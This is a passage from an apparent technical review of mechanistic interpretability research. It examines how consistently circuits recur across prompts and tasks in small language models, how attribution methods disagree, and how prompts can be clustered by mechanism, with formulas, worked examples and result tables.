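$$S_P = \left\{ c : \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{c \in C_i\} \ge P \right\}$$

*Reuse* is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the consensus:

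$$\mathrm{Reuse}@P = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Suppose three prompts give the circuits {a, b, c, d}, {a, b, c, e} and {a, b, f, g}. The consensus, meaning the parts that appear in at least half of the circuits, is {a, b, c}. It makes up 0.75 of each of the first two circuits and 0.50 of the third, so mean reuse is 0.67. The Jaccard overlap is 0.60 between the first two circuits and 0.33 for each of the other pairs. At a threshold of 100 per cent, the consensus shrinks to {a, b} and reuse falls to 0.50. The third prompt fits the original consensus less well than the other two, which is clear from the pairwise scores but not from the mean of 0.67.

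High reuse would mean little if the same parts turned up whatever the model was doing. The *specificity gap* tests for this. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the accuracy the model loses on task $A$ when researchers ablate the consensus circuit for task $B$. With $T$ tasks in total, the gap for task $A$ is

$$G_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{T - 1} \sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

If ablating the addition circuit lowers the model's accuracy on addition by 80 points, and ablating the other tasks' circuits lowers it by 50 points on average, the gap is 30 points. A gap near zero means that ablating a task's own circuit lowers accuracy on that task about as much as ablating another task's circuit does on average.

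### Components recur, and neurons mostly don't

Li and Subramani applied these measures to five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. They used six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the indirect object task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. They traced circuits on 1,000 prompts per task and measured accuracy on another 200. Each prompt's circuit was the 10 per cent of units with the highest attribution scores, which they computed once with EAP-IG and once with RelP.

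The table gives their results at a consensus threshold of 50 per cent. To calculate necessity, they take the accuracy the model loses when they ablate the consensus circuit, subtract the accuracy it loses when they ablate a random set of the same size and mix of types, and divide the difference by the model's normal accuracy.

| Unit and method | Median reuse | Specificity gap (points) | Mean necessity |
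|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 | 0.11 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 | 0.49 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 | 0.50 |

Component circuits are therefore consistent within a task but barely specific to it, while neuron circuits are specific to a task but vary within it. Replacing ablated activations with their averages instead of zeros gave the same pattern. The difference in reuse grows when a component or neuron must appear in a larger share of circuits to count as reused. Under EAP-IG, components that appear in every prompt's circuit make up 38.5 per cent of a circuit on average, whereas neuron reuse is effectively zero once a neuron has to appear in 85 per cent of circuits.

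The overlap between tasks explains the difference in specificity. Under EAP-IG, the component circuits of different tasks have an average pairwise Jaccard overlap of 0.56. Neuron circuits hardly overlap, except for those of the easy and hard science questions, which come from the same benchmark.

Reuse alone also doesn't show whether a circuit matters. On Boolean logic, component reuse was high but necessity was low, and ablating the neuron circuit for the indirect object task did not change accuracy.

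Necessity is harder to interpret for components than for neurons. On addition, Llama-3.2-3B's consensus circuit under EAP-IG contains all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, so a control set drawn from the remaining components contains no MLP blocks. Removing most of a model's MLP blocks would probably ruin performance on any task, and that alone would produce a specificity gap near zero.

A narrower test had a similar result, though. Li and Subramani kept only the components that appeared in every prompt's circuit. For each pair of tasks, they then separately ablated the components the two tasks shared and those exclusive to one task. For five of the six tasks, ablating the exclusive components reduced performance on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more. The exception was addition, where ablating them removed 95 per cent of the accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other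 tasks.

Reuse also changes during training. In OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, some components appeared in at least 95 per cent of a task's circuits. Their share of a typical circuit peaked at 44 to 67 per cent within the first 32 billion training tokens, then later fell to 26 per cent or less on every task and stayed there for the rest of the main training phase. The model performed near chance on most of the tasks for much of this time, so the early overlap may reflect the format of the prompts more than any skill at the task.

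### Features behave much like neurons

SAE features are finer than components and easier to interpret than neurons. In an appendix, Li and Subramani repeated the experiments on Gemma-2-2B with about 16,000 features at each of its 26 layers. Mean reuse under EAP-IG was 17.3 per cent for features and 9.4 per cent for neurons in the same model, while reuse for components was at least 91 per cent on every task. Most of the difference between features and neurons came from addition, where reuse was 41 per cent for features and 4 per cent for neurons.

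Feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits. The average gap was 28.3 per cent of normal accuracy for features and 29.7 per cent for neurons, while components had no gap. The main advantage of features was that their circuits were smaller, with an average of 226 features in a consensus circuit compared with 2,242 neurons.

In the indirect object task, studying only the features that recur across prompts would miss the part of the pathway that produces the answer. Ablating the 256 features shared by at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100 per cent. But when the researchers ablated the highest-scoring features on each prompt separately, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20, making the name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the shared features represent the wording of the template, and that the features that select the correct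 name differ from prompt to prompt.

At layer 22, however, the SAE did not explain 53 per cent of the variance on the task prompts. The researchers left that remainder in place during ablation, so some of what recurs across prompts may lie outside the SAE's features.

### Does the size of components explain their reuse?

Gemma-2-2B has 234 components and 239,616 neurons. This difference in number may help explain the difference in reuse, but it may not be the only cause. Reuse could differ because there are few components to choose from or because each one does a great deal.

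Having few units to choose from doesn't produce high reuse. If each circuit were a random 10 per cent of the units, each unit would appear in about 10 per cent of the circuits. Almost no units would reach the 50 per cent threshold, so reuse would be close to zero for both components and neurons.

The amount each component does is a much better explanation, at least in the Gemma models. Each MLP block in Gemma-2-2B contains 9,216 neurons, and EAP-IG nearly always ranks whole blocks above attention heads. Each circuit in this model has 24 components, of which 20 to 24 were MLP blocks on average, depending on the task. The model has only 26 MLP blocks, so two prompts that each select 22 must share at least 18, or three quarters of the circuit. The circuits for Boolean logic and the indirect object task were identical.

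Llama-3.2-3B is a better test because it has too few MLP blocks to fill a circuit. It has 28 blocks and 672 heads, and each circuit has 70 components, so at least 42 of them must be heads. On addition, the consensus circuit contains all 28 blocks and about 29 heads. If heads were selected at random, each would appear in about 6 per cent of the circuits, but each of these 29 appears in at least half. Heads also recur in larger circuits. When Li and Subramani kept the top 30 per cent of components, heads made up at least 86 per cent of the consensus circuits in both Llama models, and median reuse across all five models rose to 98 per cent.

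So the large size of MLP blocks explains most of the reuse in Gemma and some of it in Llama, but it doesn't explain why the same heads recur. Reuse also doesn't always fall when there are more units. Gemma-2-2B's feature dictionaries contain more features than the model has neurons, yet its features recur more than its neurons do. Switching to dictionaries four times as large left feature reuse unchanged on two of the three tasks tested and lowered it slightly on the third.

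How many different functions are grouped into one unit seems to matter more. Suppose an MLP block has 1,000 neurons and each prompt uses a different ten of them. The block belongs to every circuit, so reuse is 100 per cent when measured by block but close to zero when measured by neuron, and both figures are correct.

Counting recurring attention heads can hide variation in the same way, because the same head can carry different information in different tasks. Head 18 of layer 15 in Llama-3.2-3B belongs to the EAP-IG consensus circuits of all six tasks. At the end of the prompt, it gives 34 per cent of its attention to the digits in addition, 47 per cent to the names in the indirect object task and 47 per cent to the true and false values in Boolean logic. One of GPT-2 small's name mover heads varied in a similar way within a single task, depending on the order of the names.

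Recurrence can also be measured over the connections between components. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found that prompts for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small fell into two groups of templates, whose circuits overlapped strongly within each group but hardly at all between groups.

Given these results, ablating a component will affect the task on most prompts but will probably damage other tasks too. Ablating a set of neurons or features is more targeted, but the set found on one prompt may contain little of what matters for the task on another.

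### Stable groups of features

Features look much more stable when the prompts share more content. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-2-2B for facts such as the capital, currency or language of ten countries, and looked for groups of features that were active together. The appendix experiments use the same model and SAEs from the same public collection.

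On each prompt, they selected the five most active features at every token in each layer. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens correlated above 0.9. They then dropped every feature active on more than 1 per cent of ordinary text, and treated each remaining connected group as a module. The main China module was identical on prompts about the capital and the currency. The module for "language" differed by only a few links between prompts about China and Nigeria.

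Deng and colleagues tested the modules on questions worded differently from the prompts that had produced them. For each question, they ablated the module that matched it and amplified another. If a question was about China, for example, ablating the China module and amplifying the Nigeria module should make the model answer about Nigeria. They also swapped modules for relations such as "capital", and swapped a concept and a relation at once. The table shows how often the model gave the intended new answer.

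| Task | New concept | New relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformation | 48% | 23% | 19% |

On country facts, steering with only the most influential feature from each module succeeded 83, 83 and 75 per cent of the time. One feature per module therefore produces most of the effect, but steering with the whole module works better. Repeating the country experiment on the larger Gemma 2 9B gave success rates of 92 to 97 per cent.

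Most modules were fairly specific. Ablating the modules for one country and fact left the model's accuracy on the others at 100 per cent. The verb modules were much less specific, and ablating them cut accuracy on country facts to 73 per cent. The researchers also used separate verb modules for each prompt, because these steered the model better than shared ones did. They suggest that relations such as "antonym" or "past tense" depend more on attention heads than on a fixed group of features that promote certain words.

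These success rates come from modules that the researchers chose by hand, partly based on the effects of ablating them. For country facts and translation, they also defined each module as the features shared by its versions on different prompts, which makes the final module look stable by construction. A shared module also doesn't prove a causal chain, because two features that fire only on the word "China" will correlate almost perfectly across a short prompt whether or not one influences the other.

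Dropping the commonly active features removes another part of the pathway. In preliminary experiments, ablating them made the model's output incoherent, so they are clearly important.

Even so, the modules are compatible with the low feature reuse that Li and Subramani measured. Suppose half the features in a circuit represent the country and half represent the relation, and both groups are completely stable. The circuits for "capital of China" and "capital of Nigeria" share only the relation features, so their Jaccard overlap is 0.33. The circuits for "capital of China" and "currency of Nigeria" share no features, so their overlap is 0. A low average overlap can therefore come from stable modules in new combinations as well as from unstable features. Distinguishing the two requires prompts that vary one element at a time, as the country prompts do, but most task datasets vary everything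 at once.

### Prompts that need larger circuits

Comparisons of this kind usually use circuits of the same size for every prompt, but some prompts may need more of the model than others. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, measured this with *s-Trace*, which looks for a subgraph of a chosen size that reproduces the model's output as closely as possible. They ran it on ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using up to 5,000 Wikipedia passages for each model.

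An edge in s-Trace carries information into one token position at one layer, for instance through a particular head from a particular earlier token. A prompt of 100 tokens gives about 5 million edges in a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer. Each edge $e$ into a node gets a score for the size of the vector it adds there, relative to everything else that arrives:

$$I(e) = \frac{\lVert v_e \rVert_1}{\sum_{e'} \lVert v_{e'} \rVert_1}$$

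The search begins at the last token in the final layer. It adds the highest-scoring edge available, makes the inputs to that edge's source available in turn, and continues until it reaches the chosen size. The researchers then delete all the other edges and compare the model's new probabilities $\hat{P}$ for the next token with the original ones $P$:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{v} \left| P(v) - \hat{P}(v) \right|$$

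About 0.1 per cent of the edges were enough to recover the most likely next token. A subgraph with 1 per cent of the edges recovered 40 to 60 per cent of the probability mass, and recovering more required much larger subgraphs. The smallest useful subgraphs consisted mostly of edges in early layers. As the subgraphs grew, the added edges came increasingly from attention heads in later layers.

The small core was fairly stable across unrelated passages. The components it used in two passages, ignoring token positions, had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.5. That is about 20 standard deviations above the overlap in a null model that allows for the limited number of components. This is further evidence that components recur more often than by chance, on ordinary text rather than a single task. It doesn't settle the question about size, because components that write large vectors tend to score higher.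 Two passages can also use the same head to move information between entirely different words.

To measure how much computation each passage needed, Kervadec and colleagues calculated the area under the curve of error against subgraph size. Passages tended to need more computation when the model was less certain of the next token, though the correlation averaged only 0.22 across models. The amount also tended to be lower when the predicted token was common, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.45. Passages that needed more computation in one model tended to need more in others, with an average correlation of 0.52. The text therefore affects how much computation a model needs, and uncertainty and token frequency probably account for only part of this effect.

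Differences in circuit size lower the Jaccard overlap. If a circuit of 100 edges lies entirely inside one of 300, their overlap is only 0.33. Fixing the size avoids this problem, but then an easy prompt's circuit includes parts that hardly matter, which may differ at random, while a difficult prompt's circuit leaves out parts that do matter. It helps to report how much of the smaller circuit lies inside the larger one alongside the Jaccard score.

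Scoring edges by magnitude makes it feasible to study millions of them, but a large vector isn't always important. The exact percentages therefore depend on s-Trace as much as on the models, and a better search might find smaller subgraphs.

### When attribution methods disagree

Changing the attribution method can alter a circuit more than changing the task does. For the same task and model, the component circuits that Li and Subramani found with EAP-IG and RelP had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23. Circuits for two different tasks under EAP-IG had an overlap of 0.56. If the circuits in each comparison were equal in size, those from the two methods would share about 37 per cent of their components, and those for the two tasks about 72 per cent.

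The methods disagree partly because they tend to select different kinds of components. In the Gemma models, EAP-IG found circuits made almost entirely of MLP blocks, whereas RelP selected many more attention heads and drew more from later layers. The two methods also ranked components quite differently on the same prompt, with an average rank correlation of 0.36. Their neuron circuits agreed even less, with an overlap of 0.16. The contrast between components and neurons appears under both methods, so it is more trustworthy than any particular list of components or neurons.

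Smaller changes in method can matter too. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) compared seven variants of edge attribution patching on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. On the indirect object task, one variant's circuit shared a single edge with the most representative circuit, an overlap of 0.07, but the circuits had only nine and six edges, and both gave a different answer from the full model on about 70 per cent of prompts. The result for a task about comparing years is more troubling, because two circuits shared only 3 of their 35 distinct edges, yet each matched the full model's answer on about 80 per cent of prompts.

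Circuits also vary when the method stays the same. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual prompts, without gradient approximation, and found that an edge's effect typically varied across prompts by about half its average size. An average over a limited set of prompts is therefore uncertain, and edges near the cut-off can enter or leave the circuit by chance. When they repeatedly resampled the prompts in their datasets, the resulting circuits overlapped by 0.56 on average.

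Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used a different search method on five Pythia models, with fresh prompts of the same kind for each search. The circuits found in repeated searches overlapped by 0.80 in the smallest model but only 0.39 in the largest, although they did the task about equally well.

Better scoring removes some of this noise. EAP-IG gives equal weight to the gradient at every step between the corrupted and clean prompts. Wu and colleagues instead weighted each gradient by how much the activation changed during that step. The circuits they found on resampled prompts overlapped at least as much as those found with EAP-IG, and often more.

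Researchers therefore need a baseline before they take low overlap between the circuits for two kinds of prompt as evidence that the model treats them differently. The simplest baseline is the overlap among circuits found by rerunning the same method on fresh prompts of one kind, at the same circuit size. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average Jaccard overlap is at least 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. If the baseline is only 0.4, as in the largest Pythia model, an overlap of 0.37 between the circuits for two kinds of prompt is almost no evidence that the model treats them differently.

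## Sorting prompts that rely on different mechanisms

Comparing the circuits for two kinds of prompt only works if researchers already know which prompts belong together. In most circuit studies, researchers collect a few hundred prompts for one task, average the edge scores, and report a single circuit without checking which prompts belong together. That circuit describes the task well only if the model handles all the prompts in much the same way.

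If $s(e; x_i)$ is the score of edge $e$ on prompt $x_i$, the usual procedure ranks edges by

$$s_D(e) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s(e; x_i)$$

and keeps the highest. Suppose half the prompts depend on edge A, which scores 8 on them, and the other half depend on edge B, which scores 6. The averages are 4 and 3, so both edges outrank one that scores 2 on every prompt. The circuit then contains A and B, although no prompt uses both. A rarer mechanism can disappear altogether, since an edge that scores 20 on one prompt in twenty averages only 1.

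### One circuit for two unrelated tasks

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing tasks. In one experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they combined sums such as "10 + 50 =" with entity-binding prompts, where the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name what one box contains. They used 600 prompts to find each circuit, kept the 5 per cent of edges with the highest EAP-IG scores, and measured faithfulness on separate test prompts for each task.

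| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither task's circuit works on the other task, yet the mixed circuit does well on both. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28 per cent appear in both single-task circuits, 15 per cent only in the arithmetic one, 55 per cent only in the entity-binding one, and 2 per cent in neither. The mixed circuit is therefore mostly a combination of the other two. The 5 per cent budget probably makes this easy, because it lets the circuit keep about 50,000 of the model's roughly one million edges.

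The mixture doesn't have to be even. In GPT-2 small, the mixed circuit reached 88 per cent of the faithfulness of a dedicated one once prompts for the indirect object task made up 30 per cent of the data. But the result depends on the scoring method. With plain edge attribution patching, which uses a single gradient, seven of nine task pairs showed the same pattern. One exception was the mixture of arithmetic and entity binding, which scored 0.71 on arithmetic and 0.08 on entity binding.

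### Different versions of the same task

Nobody would mix arithmetic with boxes by accident. The more practical worry is that prompts for a single task also differ in how the model handles them. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the difficulty, the wording or the kind of name while keeping the task the same. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants, using the shortfall

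$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

where $f$ is faithfulness, $C_i$ is the circuit found on variant $i$, and $D_j$ is the test set for variant $j$. A transfer fails if the shortfall exceeds a noise margin, which they set by resampling the test prompts. The median margin was 5.6 percentage points.

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
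| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs, three models | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated list of names, had no failures.

One of the largest shortfalls comes from entity-binding prompts that list eight objects. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first object scores 0.27 on questions about the eighth, where the eighth object's own circuit scores 0.93. (The paper's main text gives 0.93 as the first circuit's score on its own prompts, but the full results put that at 0.80.)

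The seven pairs that fail in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms, though some are much stronger evidence than others. The table below shows four of them. Each cell gives the score of the variant's own circuit, then the score of the other variant's circuit.

| Model and variants | On the first variant | On the second variant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small: real names, "Person X" labels | 0.73, 0.60 | 0.83, 0.56 |
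| Llama: first object, eighth object | 0.97, 0.79 | 0.91, 0.52 |
| Llama: three names, added filler sentence | 0.98, 0.73 | 0.98, 0.91 |
| Qwen: fourth object, eighth object | 0.98, 0.92 | 0.93, 0.63 |

In the last two rows, one of the "failed" transfers still reproduces more than 90 per cent of the model's behaviour. The GPT-2 pair is more convincing because both shortfalls are well above the margin. Its two circuits also have a Jaccard overlap of only 0.30, compared with 0.58 for circuits found on separate halves of the same variant's prompts.

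That baseline also points to a weakness in the test. The noise margin accounts for variation in the sample of test prompts, but not in the sample used to find the circuit. A second circuit for the same variant, found from a different sample of prompts, might also fall short of the first by more than the margin, which could explain some of the reported failures.

There is independent evidence that the mechanism for entity binding changes. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) used pairs of prompts in which three possible mechanisms would lead to three different answers after patching. A *positional* mechanism looks up an item by its place in the list, such as fourth. A *lexical* mechanism uses the word in the question to find its partner, and a *reflexive* mechanism carries a pointer to the answer's own token. In Gemma-2-2B, with 20 groups of items, the positional mechanism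 controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20 per cent of the model's behaviour in the middle, where the model relied more on the other two.

This fits the Qwen result for the fourth and eighth objects. It doesn't obviously explain why Llama's circuits for the first and eighth objects don't transfer, since the positional mechanism should be strong at both ends. The model may use different components to pick out the first and last items.

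### What one-way transfer can show

Most of the pairs transfer in only one direction, and these are much harder to interpret. The circuit for a harder variant may include everything the easier variant needs. In Llama, the circuit for indirect object prompts with three names scores 0.98 on prompts with two, but the two-name circuit scores only 0.57 on prompts with three. These scores could mean that the model uses one mechanism with extra components for the third name, or two mechanisms that partly overlap.

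A more mundane explanation is that the search did badly on one of the variants. Qwen's circuit for entity-binding lists of three objects scores 0.41 on its own prompts. The circuits for the other six list lengths all pass easily on the three-object prompts, scoring at least 0.82, but the three-object circuit falls well short on all of their prompts. That one circuit produces six of the 86 one-way results, and those six are weak evidence about how Qwen handles three objects.

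The criterion also doesn't penalize overshooting. Qwen's eighth-object circuit scores 1.22 on first-object questions, which counts as a successful transfer because it exceeds the first-object circuit's own score of 0.80. But a score that far above 1 suggests that the circuit omits parts of the model that would lower the score.

Median edge overlap is nearly the same for one-way pairs (0.55) and two-way pairs (0.54), so it doesn't show whether the larger circuit contains the smaller mechanism. A more direct test would remove from the larger circuit every edge that the smaller one lacks. If what remains still handles the easier prompts but fails on the harder ones, the larger circuit probably contains the smaller mechanism plus an addition.

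Mechanisms can also differ when a transfer succeeds, because the same heads can receive different signals, as they did in Franco and colleagues' two groups of GPT-2 circuits.

### Grouping the prompts first

Rai and colleagues propose a remedy, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery*, which adds a grouping step before the usual search.

1. Score every edge separately on each prompt.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that holds 99 per cent of the total absolute score. This turns the scores into a list of ones and zeros.
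3. Compress each list to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the prompts differ most.
4. Cluster the prompts with k-means, which puts each prompt in the group with the nearest average.
5. Find one circuit per cluster with an ordinary method.
6. Test every circuit on held-out prompts from all the clusters, and repeat the exercise with random groups of the same sizes.

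The last step matters most, because a clustering algorithm returns clusters even if the model uses the same mechanism for every prompt. Existing tools can do much of the rest of the work. *CircuitKIT* (2026), for example, offers thirteen circuit-discovery algorithms that run on a user's own dataset.

In all three models, the method sorted mixtures of tasks into clusters that each contained prompts from just one task. In GPT-2, circuits from the indirect object clusters scored near zero on sequence completion and vice versa, whereas circuits from random groups worked on both. But these tasks are so different that sorting the prompts by their wording would probably have separated them too.

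Clustering prompts within a task gave mixed results. For the seven pairs of variants that fail in both directions, 87 to 100 per cent of prompts landed in a cluster dominated by their own variant, compared with 50 per cent for random groups. The circuits separated the variants less clearly. In four of the seven pairs, each circuit covered a different variant, and a fifth pair showed a weaker version of this pattern. Random groups produced such a split for two pairs. For the other 129 pairs, clustering wasn't consistently better than splitting the prompts at random.

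Some of the clusters agree with other evidence. In GPT-2, indirect object prompts separated roughly by name order, while in Qwen and Llama the two orders shared a cluster. In the entity-binding task, prompts about the first and eighth objects mostly formed their own clusters, and prompts about the middle ones were spread over several. The middle positions may have no sharp boundaries. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a mixture of mechanisms that changes gradually along the list, and in Qwen the edge overlap between positions falls steadily with distance, from at least 0.60 for neighbours to 0.41 for the first and eighth.

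### Choosing the number of groups

For the mixtures of tasks, Rai and colleagues chose the number of clusters with the *gap statistic*, which asks whether the clusters are tighter than clusters in data with no structure. If $W_K$ measures the spread within $K$ clusters, and $W_K^{(b)}$ is the same quantity for the $b$-th of $B$ sets of random points, then

$$\mathrm{Gap}(K) = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \log W_K^{(b)} - \log W_K .$$

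They used 20 random sets and chose the smallest number of clusters $K$ for which $\mathrm{Gap}(K) \ge \mathrm{Gap}(K+1) - s_{K+1}$, where $s_{K+1}$ allows for variation among the random sets. This gave seven clusters for GPT-2 (two tasks), seven for Qwen (three tasks) and eleven for Llama (four tasks).

The rule for choosing $K$ failed within tasks. It typically returned ten clusters for sets with only two or three variants, so the researchers set $K$ to the number of variants instead. The within-task results therefore show what clustering can recover when the number of variants is already known, which it would not be in a new dataset.

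An alternative is to make the number of clusters part of the optimisation. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, did this for a slightly different problem, in which they sampled 500 answers to a single ambiguous question and grouped them by both meaning and feature attributions. They minimise

$$H(C) + \beta_e D^{(e)} + \beta_a D^{(a)}$$

where $H(C)$ is the entropy of the cluster sizes, which grows as the answers spread over more clusters, and the $D$ terms measure how badly the clusters summarise the answers' meanings and attributions. A cluster splits when the better fit outweighs the extra entropy. This only moves the choice elsewhere, because the two $\beta$ weights determine how fine the clusters are. With very small weights everything ends up in one cluster, and with very large ones every answer gets its own.

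Their work also shows that mechanisms can vary even when the prompt stays the same. Some answers with similar meanings had quite different attributions, and some with different meanings had similar ones.

### Task heads that different prompts share

A prompt's wording can change without sending the model down a new pathway. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two very different ways of asking for the same thing. One is an instruction-based prompt, such as "The capital city of Japan is", and the other is an example-based prompt, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:".

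They converted each attention head's output directly into the words it most promotes, and looked for heads whose top words describe the task instead of the answer, which they call *lexical task heads*. One head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "cities" on both of these prompts and "companies" when the question is who makes a product. Across 17 tasks, an average of 73 per cent of a task's lexical task heads were the same for both prompting styles.

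To test whether the shared heads have the same function in both prompt styles, the researchers averaged the heads' outputs over prompts of one style and patched them into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". Outputs from either style improved accuracy by similar amounts, while those from a related task, such as naming the country's currency, did not. The heads' outputs therefore seem to be interchangeable between the two styles.

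Prompts that the model answered correctly activated more of these heads, and activated them more strongly, than prompts it failed. Replacing the heads' outputs on failed prompts with amplified averages from successful ones repaired some of the failures. Other failures seemed to come from a competing task. After the example "Hwasong-6: North Korea", the model may start naming a product's country instead of its manufacturer, and the heads for that unintended task become more active.

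This complicates clustering. If a head's signal is weaker on some prompts, its edges may fall below the cut-off there, and those prompts will appear to use a different circuit. To help distinguish a weak mechanism from a different one, researchers could patch a signal from one cluster into the other and check whether this restores the behaviour.

The 73 per cent figure covers only heads selected because their top words described the task. A head qualified if one of its top ten words matched a prepared list on at least 10 per cent of prompts, which is a loose standard. Patching these heads recovered 10 to 90 per cent of performance, depending on the task. Earlier work on *function vectors*, another kind of task signal, found that the heads that produce them from instructions are mostly different from those that produce them from examples. Instructions and examples therefore share part of a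 pathway, but that part may be small for some tasks.

### Circuits for a single prompt

Finding a separate circuit for every prompt would avoid averaging across prompts, but scores from one prompt are noisy. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) kept 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges for the indirect object task. A circuit from one prompt recovered less than half of the model's performance on that prompt, while a circuit from the whole dataset recovered about 65 per cent overall. They attribute the single-prompt result to noisy gradients and to scoring edges one at a time, which ignores how edges interact.

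The usual faithfulness score is also unreliable on one prompt, because its denominator can be tiny. On one multiple-choice question, the model's preference for the right option was −0.04, compared with −0.16 on a corrupted version of the question. A circuit with a preference of 0.10 gets a faithfulness of about 2.2, even though it misses the model's value by more than the whole gap. Wu and Barez instead use

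$$NDF = 1 - \min\left( \left| \frac{L_M - L_C}{L_M - L_{M'}} \right|, 1 \right)$$

where $L_M$ is the model's preference on the question, $L_C$ is the circuit's, and $L_{M'}$ is the model's on the corrupted version. This score stays between 0 and 1 and penalises overshooting as much as undershooting. The circuit in the example scores 0.

One way to find better circuits is to write nine paraphrases of the question, build a circuit from each version, and keep whichever works best on the original. On questions from the MMLU exam benchmark, this method needed 1.3 per cent of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's edges to reach an average score of 0.6, while using the original question alone took about half of all the edges. Averaging the scores over the paraphrases was no better than using the original alone, possibly because it gave less weight to edges that only the original needs.

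Choosing the best of ten circuits on the same question that measures their success inflates the result, but there is some evidence that the result is not pure luck. For one indirect object prompt, 66 edges appeared in all of the 500-edge circuits found from the prompt itself, its stand-ins and the whole dataset. Another 23 were missing only from the original prompt's circuit. Two single-prompt circuits can therefore differ because of noise in the search, so it is safer to compare the edges that appear in the circuits for several paraphrases.

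### Circuits that distinguish token positions

Most of these methods also add up an edge's scores over all the tokens in a prompt, which causes the same trouble as averaging over prompts. An edge that scores 100 at one token and −95 at another totals 5 and looks unimportant. An edge that scores 100 at a single token ranks below one that scores 15 at each of ten tokens. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured the effect of cancellation in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. Allowing scores to cancel changed 17 per cent of the edges in the top 1 per cent, compared with 4 per cent when they only changed the sample of prompts.

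The method scores each edge separately at each position. It also scores the connections that attention makes between positions, by estimating the effect of replacing a single query, key or value vector with the corresponding one from a corrupted prompt. The resulting circuits matched the model's answers as often as position-blind ones but used far fewer edges.

Comparing prompts of different lengths requires a way to align their tokens. Haklay and colleagues use a *schema*, which divides every prompt into labelled spans, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. They add up an edge's scores within each span and then average over prompts. A language model can write the schema, and it does better when it is also given the tokens that most affect the model under study. For prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", it put all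 four digits of the starting year in one span without this information, but with it separated the first two digits from the last two, as a human-designed schema did.

Every prompt under a schema must have the same spans in the same order. If some prompts mention the giver before the recipient and others do the reverse, a schema with those two labels can't cover both orders, so the researcher has to sort the prompts before looking for the circuit.

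## Building a map of connections that holds across contexts

The methods described so far start from prompts, so their results hold only for similar prompts. The alternative is to read the connections between a model's parts directly from its weights, for all inputs, much as a programmer can read source code without running it. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe this as an ambitious hope of mechanistic interpretability. It has proved difficult. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, explain that Anthropic's researchers turned to attribution graphs for single prompts largely to avoid the main obstacle.

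Such a map lists the connections a model could use, but the ones it uses on a given prompt depend on which features are active and where the attention heads attend.

### The fixed part of a connection

Two features can have a connection of fixed strength only if nothing nonlinear lies between them. SAE features on either side of an MLP block fail this condition. If $z$ is the activation of a feature before the block, $z'$ the activation of a feature after it, and $y$ the block's output, the usual estimate of the earlier feature's contribution is

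$$z \left( \frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\, \frac{\partial y}{\partial z} \right)$$

The last factor depends on which of the block's neurons are on. Suppose the earlier feature acts through one neuron that raises the later feature and another that lowers it, each by 1 per unit of activation. The connection's strength is 1 when only the raising neuron is on, −1 when only the lowering neuron is on, and 0 when both are on. Averaging the strength over prompts doesn't help, because the average could be 0 even if the connection is strong on most of them.

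The transcoders that Dunefsky and colleagues developed avoid this problem, because only addition lies between one feature's output and the next feature's input (setting normalisation aside). That leaves the virtual weight as the fixed part of the connection and the source's activation as the part that varies. For a cross-layer transcoder, the virtual weight adds up everything the source writes before the target reads:

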